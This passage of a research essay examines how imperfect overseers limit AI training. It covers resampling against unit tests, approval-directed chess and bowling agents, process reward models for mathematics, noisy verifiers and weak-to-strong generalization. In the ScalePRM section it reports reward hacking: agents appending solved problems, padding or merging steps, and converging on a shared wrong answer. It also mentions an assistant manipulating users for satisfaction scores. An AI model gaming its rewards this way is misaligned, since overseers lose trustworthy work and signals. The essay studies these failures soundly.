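| Share of answers that are right | $f = 0.1$ | $f = 0.01$ | $f = 0$ |
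|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 96% | 100% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% | 100% |

To get 90% accuracy on the harder problem, the overseer could pass only about one in 500 wrong answers. If $f = 0$, as with a proof checker, every answer that passes is right, and a low $t$ only means the agent needs more attempts, unless the checker rejects every right answer the agent can produce.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested the limit on programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each of several models. As overseers, they used the short sets of unit tests that come with the benchmarks, each of which runs a program on a particular input and checks the output. They then ran the passing programs on much larger hidden sets of tests to find out which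 were correct.

Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the short tests and then fail the long ones. For several of the models, even the programs that passed the short tests were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the short tests contained only whole numbers. Much of the effect came from coding problems whose tests were poor, but these were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

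Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. When the harm from a false pass was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero. The best number depended heavily on the model. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

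False passes become more common with more attempts because problems differ in difficulty. On any one problem, the formula gives the same accuracy for the first attempt as for the hundredth. But easy problems soon produce a passing answer, so the ones still open after several rejections are mostly hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values observed for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In their model, 58% of the problems are easy, Llama gets 87% of attempts right on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then right about 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that passes only on the second attempt and 42% for one that passes only on the third. The overseer judges as well on the third attempt as on the first, but far fewer of the programs it sees are correct.

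*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. It grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed, and had human experts recheck a sample of the passing answers. Passing answers were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models doing the same rechecking underestimated how often the answers were wrong, so using them to measure an overseer's error rate could make that rate look too low.

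Theory has moved towards analysing the agent and overseer together. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), how far the result falls short of the best possible depends on both the overseer's error rates and how well the agent's attempts cover the good answers. This coverage is $p$ in the formula above, and if $p$ is zero, no overseer can help.

The formula also treats $f$ as a fixed property of the overseer, but it depends on the model being checked too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often than wrong answers from weaker ones. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passed answers that were wrong, not the share of wrong answers that passed. Suppose a stronger model is right 80% of the time and the overseer misses 30% of its mistakes. About 92% of its passed answers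 are right, compared with 69% for the model that was right 20% of the time and whose mistakes passed 10% of the time. Even so, if a stronger model's mistakes pass more often, a value of $f$ measured on today's model may be too low for the next one.

Adding more overseers does not always help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also found that asking more language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to get through if the judges share blind spots. Shared blind spots also decided whether a majority of chess players could beat its best member.

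### A chess network and a bowling agent

Two experiments compare an overseer with an agent that chooses actions directly by the overseer's ratings. In the first, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish as the overseer. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This gave 15.3 billion ratings. They then trained neural networks to predict the ratings and had them play the move with the highest prediction, without searching through continuations as Stockfish does. This is very close to Christiano's definition of an approval-directed agent.

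A copying variant learned only which move Stockfish rated highest. Among small networks trained on the same million games, the one that chose moves by their ratings had an Elo score (a measure of playing strength) 492 points higher than the copying network's. It also solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 65.7% for the copying network.

Part of this advantage came from having more data, since a position with 30 legal moves gives 30 ratings but only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave both networks 40 million training examples, the lead fell to 252 Elo points, which still means taking about 81% of the points in a match. They think the rest of the lead remains because the copy sees only the best move and never learns whether the second-best was nearly as good or a disaster. They suspect that training it on the engine's preferences over all the moves would largely close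 the gap. So in this case ratings helped mainly because they carry more information, not because the copy had hit an imitation ceiling. Both networks were still weaker than Stockfish.

Their largest network reached 2299 in a tournament of chess programs, and the version of Stockfish that trained it reached 2711. The network was rated 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but ratings from the two pools aren't comparable. The network fell short of its overseer for two reasons, although the policy improvement argument might suggest it would at least match it. One is that the network only predicts Stockfish's ratings of moves, and its predictions contain errors. The other is that it had almost nothing to gain, because this version of Stockfish already plays by rating each legal move and picking the highest. In the error bound, the sum that is large when a poor player has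 good judgement is therefore close to zero, and only the loss from errors remains. Ruoss and colleagues say the method is unlikely to produce a player much better than the engine behind the ratings.

The network also had a weakness in positions it was winning easily. Stockfish gave a rating of 100% to every move that led to a forced checkmate, whether in three moves or thirteen. With several moves at the top of the scale, the network might switch between winning plans and sometimes end up with a draw or even a loss. Each move was fine if a player like Stockfish took over afterward, but the network had to finish the game itself. This can't happen in the proof, because the number of steps is fixed and the ratings take account of how many are left. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five all looked certain to win.

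People, unlike Stockfish, are often much better at judging than at doing. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling. Each person played two games to set a baseline, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, then trained an agent for fifteen minutes by signalling how good or bad its play looked. The agent learned to predict this feedback and always took the action it predicted would be rated highest, without considering later feedback.

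On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes, and by the end of the fifteen minutes they had also passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents beat the person who had trained them, and the other three roughly matched theirs. Two standard reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time. The agents also beat an earlier system that had learned from human demonstrations, which Warnell and colleagues take as a sign that feedback is better than demonstration when a task is hard to perform but easy to criticise. Bowling fits that description, since anyone can see whether a ball curved into the pins, but making it curve there takes good timing.

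However, the trainers weren't giving approval in the strict sense. Warnell and colleagues noticed that they tended to respond only after the pins had fallen, usually two to four seconds after the throw, so the method credited each signal to whatever the agent had done in the previous few seconds. The trainers were therefore judging results at least as much as actions, and counting fallen pins takes no foresight. The experiment was also small, with nine trainers, one game and a baseline of two games each. It is good evidence that people can train an agent to play better than they do, but weaker evidence that they could have done so by rating each throw in advance. The chess overseer did give ratings in advance, but was as good at playing as at judging.

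So if the weaker party sets the limit, Hugh's limit is how well he can judge actions. His skill at the task matters only if he rates actions by imagining that he will finish the job himself. Even if Hugh can't bowl, his agent can bowl well as long as Hugh can recognize a good throw.

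## Step-by-step feedback in mathematics: what the experiments found

The bowling trainers usually gave feedback after the pins fell, so their agents learned mostly from results. Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison between judging results and judging actions, because a program can check a written solution's final answer and a person can read the steps leading to it. A mark on a single step is close to approval, since it rates the step itself rather than its result.

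### Building and using a process reward model

To build a process reward model, developers have a language model write several solutions to each problem, one step per line. People then mark the steps, usually stopping at the first mistake. The reward model learns from these marks to estimate the probability that each line is correct.

The simplest use is reranking, in which the agent writes many solutions and the reward model picks one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with steps rated 0.98, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.97 scores 0.89. One with steps rated 0.99, 0.99, 0.30 and 0.95 scores 0.28, so a single doubtful step can give a solution a low score. Multiplying also penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps rated 0.97 each score only 0.54.

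Reranking leaves the agent unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the ratings to train it. In Uesato, Kushman and colleagues' version, the agent writes 96 candidates for the next line, keeps the one with the highest rating and continues from there. The developers then train the agent to imitate the finished solutions, and repeat the procedure several times. This applies Christiano's rule to lines of arithmetic. The procedure selects each line by that line's rating alone, so the training is myopic. Some foresight does enter through the ratings, because the annotators had to mark a step as a major mistake if the correct solution was out of reach without undoing it.

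### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comparison of outcome and process training in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The outcome-trained model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and learned from those that ended in the right answer. The process-trained model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model then answered test questions by majority vote among 96 attempts. The process-trained model got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the outcome-trained model 23.5%, although process training needed hundreds of words of human writing per problem and outcome training needed only the final answer.

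The researchers also had people look for mistakes in the solutions that reached the right answer, and here the agents differed much more.

| Training | Selection of the answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
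| Ratings from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ratings of steps | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning requires either process feedback or a reward model that emulates it. They contrast the 3.8% for training on step ratings with 12.4%, the best result for an agent trained directly on final answers. But the 12.4% agent had never learned from human solutions. An agent that learned from human solutions before training on final answers did just as well as the one trained on step ratings. So a good part of the difference came from starting with examples of sound reasoning, and the step ratings may have added little.

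The 5.5% is more surprising, because that agent was trained without anyone marking individual steps. Its reward model had learned only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Yet the reward model's ratings agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and checking the solution against it. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction scores by manipulating its users.

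The reasoning error rates are also rough estimates, because two people checked 200 solutions per agent and often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both of them found lowers the 12.4% to 2.1% and the 3.8% to 0.5%. Counting every mistake that either of them found raises the rates to 22.8% and 7.1%. The agents rank in the same order each time, but differences of a point or two between them are too small to be meaningful.

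The process reward model was also trained partly on outcome labels. The researchers had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, too few to train a model from scratch, so they started from the outcome reward model and adjusted it using the step labels.

### Harder problems and many more labels

Lightman and colleagues had far more labels and used MATH, a much harder set of problems. Their labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unpromising. The agent, built on the base model of GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution that the process reward model rated highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from.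 It also led on 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics contests, where the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3% respectively.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the two reward models had different training data. The outcome reward model learned from more than ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. The process reward model learned from solutions picked to be difficult. The labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, since each was certain to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a later test, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

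To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, using their large process reward model as the overseer. One small model learned from the overseer's marks on each step, another only from whether the overseer had found any mistake in the solution, and a third only from whether the final answer matched the answer key. Step marks gave the best results at every dataset size. The answer key gave the worst, apparently because it rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, like that of the student with the false factor rule. Process supervision therefore has two advantages over an answer key. The overseer stops rewarding such solutions, which it could also do by giving a single verdict on each whole solution, and it shows where the first mistake is.

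Step labels improved final answers here, though they had made little difference on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues note that they used a more capable base model, much more feedback and harder problems. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, since neither study varied them separately.

### An overseer who can't be wrong by much

Both studies helped their overseers judge well. Uesato and colleagues gave each annotator the reference solution along with the problem and the model's attempt, so an annotator who believed the false factor rule would have had a correct factorisation to compare with the bad line. They also removed about 20% of the data by excluding the work of annotators who disagreed too often with the others and dropping problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous.

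Lightman and colleagues used known answers at a different point, to pick out wrong solutions for the labellers. In their controlled comparison, the overseer was much stronger than the models it supervised, whose original training used roughly 200 times less computing power.

The experiments therefore measure how much an agent gains when its overseer can recognise a bad step. Neither study compared overseers of different ability, so the results don't show what happens when the overseer can't recognise one. Lightman and colleagues also used the ratings only for reranking. Agents trained against a reward model often adapt to its mistakes, but theirs had no opportunity to because it never learned from the model.

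The annotators could presumably have solved the grade-school problems themselves, so their marks aren't evidence that people can judge steps in work they couldn't do.

### Labels made by finishing the solution

Marking steps by hand is expensive, so many developers have replaced the annotator with a program. They cut a solution off after some step, have a language model finish it several times, and check the answers. If five of eight attempts are right, the step can get a "soft" label of 5/8, or a "hard" label of "correct", which requires only one successful attempt. In the notation of the previous section, the soft label estimates $Q_H(s,a)$, the chance of success if the agent takes action $a$ and Hugh finishes, except that the language model takes Hugh's place.

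That is different from whether the step is correct. A model that continues from "$x + 3 = 4$ or $2 - x = 4$" gets $x = 1$ and $x = -2$, which match the answer key, so the false line gets full marks. Conversely, dividing both sides by $x + 3$ is valid, but it is labelled a mistake if the completing model can't get any further. These labels therefore pass the completing model's weaknesses on to the overseer. Another objection, from Farquhar and colleagues, is that such labels bring outcomes back into a method meant to do without them.

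Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, had trained reward models on such labels with disappointing results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they measured the harm from such labels by comparing three sources of labels in two tests. The first, ProcessBench, is a collection of solutions in which human experts have marked the first mistake. A model's score is the harmonic mean of how often it finds the first mistake in flawed solutions and how often it accepts correct ones. The second test was choosing the best of eight solutions, with results averaged over seven sets of problems.

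| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the solution | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels found the first mistake in 35.7% of flawed solutions to olympiad problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on automatic labels. The human labels covered only problems from the MATH dataset, so what the model learned from them carried over to harder problems.

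In the test on final answers, though, the ranking is reversed. The differences there are small, and a simple majority vote beat all three models with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions by hand to explain the reversal, and found that their agent often reached right answers by flawed reasoning, more so on harder problems. A reward model that detects the flaw marks the solution down, and so scores worse on this test than one that misses it. When they tested reward models on solutions with right answers and faulty steps, every openly available model except their own new ones caught fewer than half of the faults on average. Several models had drifted into judging outcomes. In more than 40% of solutions, their lowest rating fell on the last line, which gives the answer.

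Lightman and colleagues measured their reward models by final answers alone. Their 78.2% result shows that step labels help find correct answers, but it can't show how well the model judges reasoning.

To remedy this, the Qwen researchers kept a solution only if the automatic method and a language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter reward model, which used the same filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in choosing among eight solutions. But o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained for general reasoning, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when the researchers simply asked it to find the mistake. A model that reasons well seems able to judge steps well without much training as a judge.

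### How much a final answer can teach

If step labels are expensive and automatic ones unreliable, it matters whether an agent needs them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie studied this question mathematically in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. Suppose every step has a true reward, but the data contain only the total for each attempt. One can look for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards in each attempt add up to its recorded total, and then train an agent on those rewards.

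Errors in different parts of an attempt can cancel. A rule that overrates the first half of every attempt by 0.3 and underrates the second half by 0.3 still fits all the totals. The method works anyway because different attempts pass through the same situations. If two openings lead to the same midpoint and the same ending follows both, the difference between the totals is the difference between the openings. The totals still don't reveal a constant shift between halves, but that shift affects all the openings equally, so it doesn't change which is best.

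Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the resulting error in estimating how well any new agent $\pi$ would do is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $T$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded attempts, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate rules. $C$ measures coverage: it is large if the new agent often takes actions that are rare in the data. For a fixed error, the necessary $n$ grows with $T^3$, so doubling the length of the task multiplies the data needed by at most eight. This is the sense in which outcome supervision is no harder statistically, "up to polynomial factors" in the length of the task. Many researchers had expected the cost to grow exponentially.

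The theorem is weaker for language models than it sounds. A language model's situation is the whole text so far, so two attempts that diverge never reach the same situation again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that coverage therefore has to hold for entire texts, which can be exponentially harder to achieve.

The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards measure sound reasoning, the student with the false factor rule is a counterexample, because the student gets a perfect total despite a bad step. No amount of such data would teach an agent that the rule is false. If the rewards measure only whether the answer is right, the assumption holds, but the theorem gives no reason to expect sound steps.

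Learning from totals has a further limit when the agent has to gather its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that learns efficiently from totals in many such cases. But they also constructed a two-step task in which the number of attempts an agent needs grows exponentially with $d$, the number of features that determine the reward, if the agent sees only totals. With a reward after each step, the number grows only as $d^2$.

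*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also shows that an agent can learn the worse path if its reward after each step is the chance that another model would complete the solution correctly from there. Suppose one first step gives the completing model a 50% chance of success, but an agent that knows the right second step can make success certain. Another first step gives an 80% chance whatever the agent does next. Over two steps, the first path earns $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ and the second earns $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$, so the agent learns the second path even though the first would guarantee success.

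The remedy is to reward the change in the chance of success, which theorists call the advantage. If the chance at the start was $v$, the first path receives a total reward of $(0.5 - v) + (1 - 0.5) = 1 - v$ and the second receives $0.8 - v$. The intermediate value cancels, and the agent learns the better path. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that this works whichever model finishes the solutions, even a poor one. The overseer's incompetence does no lasting harm here if the agent plans for the whole sum and the answer key is right. A myopic agent would still take the 80% opening, just as the agent in the previous section declined a chess sacrifice that its overseer couldn't have followed up.

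### Why DeepSeek dropped step ratings, and how they came back

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. When a model supplies the ratings, reward hacking is inevitable, and developers have to keep retraining the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues, which is why DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers.

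R1 didn't need step ratings because its training problems in mathematics and programming had checkable answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that its training method also compares several attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as 0.75 better than average and each wrong one as 0.25 worse. The agent learns from this which approaches work, but not which lines are right. The guide suggests that step ratings might even have hindered R1 from learning to correct itself, by interfering with each line before the model could notice its own mistake. That is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, not an experimental result.

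DeepSeek's third objection concerns the overseer's quality, and better overseers have since weakened it. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (*ScalePRM*, 2025) built a process reward model without human labels or known answers. A 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these labels.

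The resulting reward model scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the labels came from a single check. It also slightly outperformed a reward model whose labels came from a checker that was given the right answer, which scored 66.4. Having the answer seems to have made that checker less reliable, as it passed flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and failed sound steps in solutions that didn't. Annotators with a reference solution might make the same mistakes, though a full solution gives them more to check against than an answer alone.

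Rahman and colleagues next used their reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter agent. The best reward model wrote out its reasons for each mark before giving a verdict. The agent trained with it averaged 41.1% on three sets of competition problems, while the same agent trained on true answers averaged 38%. Across six sets, the averages were 47.4% and 43.9%. Random rewards left the agent at 29.7%, which rules out the possibility that any reward would have helped. On the three sets, agents trained with reward models that gave no reasons did worse than the agent trained on true answers, averaging 34.0% with marks on each step and 33.5% with a single verdict. The written reasoning therefore mattered more than the division into steps.

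Another experiment rewarded the agent for agreeing with itself. The agent wrote 16 solutions, and those with the most common answer earned the reward. At first this worked about as well as training on true answers. After 150 rounds, performance collapsed because the agent had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. The reward model had also been built from majority votes, but over a fixed set of solutions, and it didn't change during the agent's training. With self-agreement, the reward depended on the agent's current answers, so the agent could raise it by making those answers match, whether or not they were correct.

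*ScalePRM* is a better test than the earlier studies of whether an agent can outgrow its overseer, because its overseer had no answer key. But the checker was more than four times the size of the agent, and the reward model was twice the agent's size. When a 14-billion-parameter model did the checking instead, the reward model still reached 65.1 on ProcessBench, but *ScalePRM* doesn't report training an agent with that reward model.

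DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking also proved right. Some agents solved the assigned problem badly and then appended an unrelated problem they had already solved. The reward model gave full marks for the appended problem, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Strict format rules stopped this. Other agents exploited a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. On that part, a failed solution with three sound steps out of four scores $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.30$. If the agent splits the same work into twenty steps, nineteen of them sound, it scores 0.38 for a solution that is no better. Under a third scheme, which divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, agents put the whole solution into one step.

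The most successful use of the individual marks was to reinforce only correct steps in successful solutions and discourage only incorrect steps in failed ones. With a penalty to control the number of steps, this method reached 44.0% on the three sets.

### Practice in 2026

Where a program can check the answer, developers still mainly reward correct final answers, and those who use step ratings usually add them to that reward. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes adding the average step rating to the reward for a right answer as common practice. The paper's own method adjusts the reward for each part of a solution by that part's rating, then raises or lowers all these rewards depending on whether the answer was right. With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, this method raised accuracy on MATH problems from 61.2% to 64.4%. Adding the average rating reached 64.0%, so most of the gain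 came from using step ratings at all. On a harder contest, with a 7-billion-parameter agent, adding the average did worse than rewarding final answers alone, although that test has only 30 problems.

When Ding and colleagues trained an agent on step ratings alone, its solutions grew shorter until it wrote only meaningless strings. They think this happened because their method compares each rating with a fixed average. A necessary but unremarkable opening step falls below the average, so training makes that step less likely, along with everything that would have followed it. They conclude that even perfectly accurate step ratings would be unsafe when used alone in this way.

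Uesato and colleagues also trained agents on step ratings, and those agents didn't collapse. One likely reason is that each line was compared with 95 alternatives, so a dull but necessary step only had to be the best way to continue. An approval-directed agent makes the same kind of comparison. But the training also lasted only five rounds and started from human solutions, so the comparison may not be what prevented collapse.

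DeepSeek's first objection, that nobody knows what a step is, still applies. Ding and colleagues cut solutions at the five points where the agent was least certain of its next word, which often mark a turn in the reasoning. Training with these cuts raised the agent's accuracy from 49.8% to 64.4%. When they cut the text into equal lengths instead, accuracy after training was only 29.8%, and with random cuts it was 2.4%. The same overseer rated the work each time, so even a competent overseer can make an agent much worse if it has to judge pieces that make no sense by themselves.

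Step ratings are needed most for problems without checkable answers. A proof has no final number to look up, and some developers now train models to check their own proofs line by line. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives creative writing as a case where rewarding only the outcome may not be enough. But there is much less evidence from such fields. Rahman and colleagues' method needs no answers, but they tested it only on mathematics, where they could afterwards check its results against known answers.

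## When the overseer is wrong: errors that wash out, errors that are copied, errors that are exploited

The researchers in the mathematics experiments tried to prevent overseer mistakes, for example by giving annotators a reference solution. Most overseers get no such help and make mistakes. The damage depends less on how often they make them than on whether the mistakes follow a pattern and whether the agent can produce the answers that trigger them. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach roughly this conclusion in *Checking the Checkers* from a survey of 58 studies, most of them about programs or language models that mark an agent's answers right or wrong during reinforcement learning.

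### Random mistakes and why they cancel

Suppose again that an overseer passes right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0, right answers earn $t$ on average and wrong ones earn $f$. Training methods like the one behind DeepSeek's R1 compare each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, so anything that raises all the rewards equally drops out. The agent learns from the gap

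$$J = t - f.$$

A perfect overseer has $J = 1$, and one who tosses a coin has $J = 0$. An overseer who gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time, at random, has $J = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so training still pushes the agent towards right answers, but a fifth as strongly as it would with a perfect overseer.

This overseer is little use for comparing a single pair of answers. It scores the right answer above the wrong one 36% of the time, below it 16% of the time, and otherwise gives both the same score. But over 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, the right answers will average about 0.6 and the wrong ones about 0.4, and chance will typically move either average by only about 0.015. The mistakes cancel because every right answer is equally likely to be misscored, and so is every wrong one. Similarly, a student whose tutor mismarks lines at random learns the same algebra as other students, but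 more slowly.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always check correctly. They trained small language models on the program's verdicts, which they deliberately corrupted in some runs. With correct verdicts, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors in 20% or 50% of the verdicts delayed the improvement but mostly left the final accuracy about the same.

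Ang Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed every verdict on 40% of their training questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. When the verdicts on half of the questions were reversed, the model learned nothing, as expected when $J = 0$.

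The formula is less reliable for other models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another experiment in the survey, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for straying from the original model, random mistakes lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. False passes also did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. So random mistakes wash out in principle, but training may end before they do.

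### Agents that improved under worthless overseers

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, on rewards unrelated to its answers raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This result alone doesn't show that an overseer's competence hardly matters.

But an overseer who rates at random has $J = 0$, so no correct signal is left once the errors cancel. The improvement must come from somewhere else, and researchers disagree about where. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. It attributes the Qwen model's improvement to contamination, meaning that the model had probably seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems,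 while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) doubts that contamination affected its own experiments. It attributes the effect of random rewards to a rule in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update, and argues that this rule mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that if a model can already do something useful with a prompt, some of the updates from coin-toss rewards will happen to reinforce it.

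On all these accounts, the agent draws on ability it already had. Its progress is therefore not evidence of a good overseer, and a test older than the model is a poor way to measure the effect of faulty ratings.

Shao and colleagues also reported large improvements from an answer key in which every answer was wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer written in a different form. A fuller check led them to discard 16.4% of the data.

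They then trained the same Qwen model on answers that really were wrong. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of contest problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. When half the answers were wrong, five modified training algorithms, including one designed for noisy data, failed to recover the lost performance.

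Zhu and Kang also studied naturally occurring human mistakes in a dataset that pairs questions in English with database queries. They checked 600 training examples and had to correct 372. Across five models, training on the corrected examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals.

### When the mistakes match the agent's own

Lv found that training tolerates a lot of error, but Zhu and Kang found that it doesn't. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error. Lv's reversed verdicts were unrelated to the agent's own tendencies. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers came from the same Qwen model they then trained, so an agent already prone to a mistake was rewarded for making it. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct answer key, because its own mistakes were easy to reproduce.

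A wrong label does less damage if the agent would never give that answer. Every attempt at the problem then fails, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them, and the problem is wasted. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore separates wrong labels that the model can produce from those it can't.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used each model's own most common wrong answer as the false label, but found less harm. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most of their models did nearly as well as with correct labels. Qwen models still did well on mathematics and science at 70%, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got clearly worse at 50%. The disagreement with Zhu and Kang may partly be about what counts as robust. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of labels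 wrong, which others might well call close to the result with correct labels.

The same experiments suggest that a competent agent is partly protected from its overseer's errors. On mathematics, the Llama model fitted wrong labels almost as quickly as right ones, and even its correct answers often came after reasoning that didn't support them, so it seems to have been memorising. The researchers then trained a small Llama model further on mathematical text, and after that on worked examples that included the reasoning. It could then improve under reinforcement learning even when 70% of the labels were wrong.

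### A weak overseer and a student that knows better

If the algebra tutor believes the false factor rule, marking more lines only makes the error easier to learn. An agent trained to predict the tutor's marks will probably come to believe the rule too, unless it has an independent reason to doubt it.

A large language model might have such a reason, because it has read a great deal of correct algebra. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether this is enough. They worked at OpenAI, and their question was how people could supervise models much more capable than themselves. Since no such models existed, they let a small model stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on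 correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. In chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best move, it recovered almost none of the gap under the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was closer to it in strength. When students had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, they recovered only about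 a tenth of the gap, and rarely more than a fifth. This result is discouraging for approval-directed agents, which depend on predicting people's preferences.

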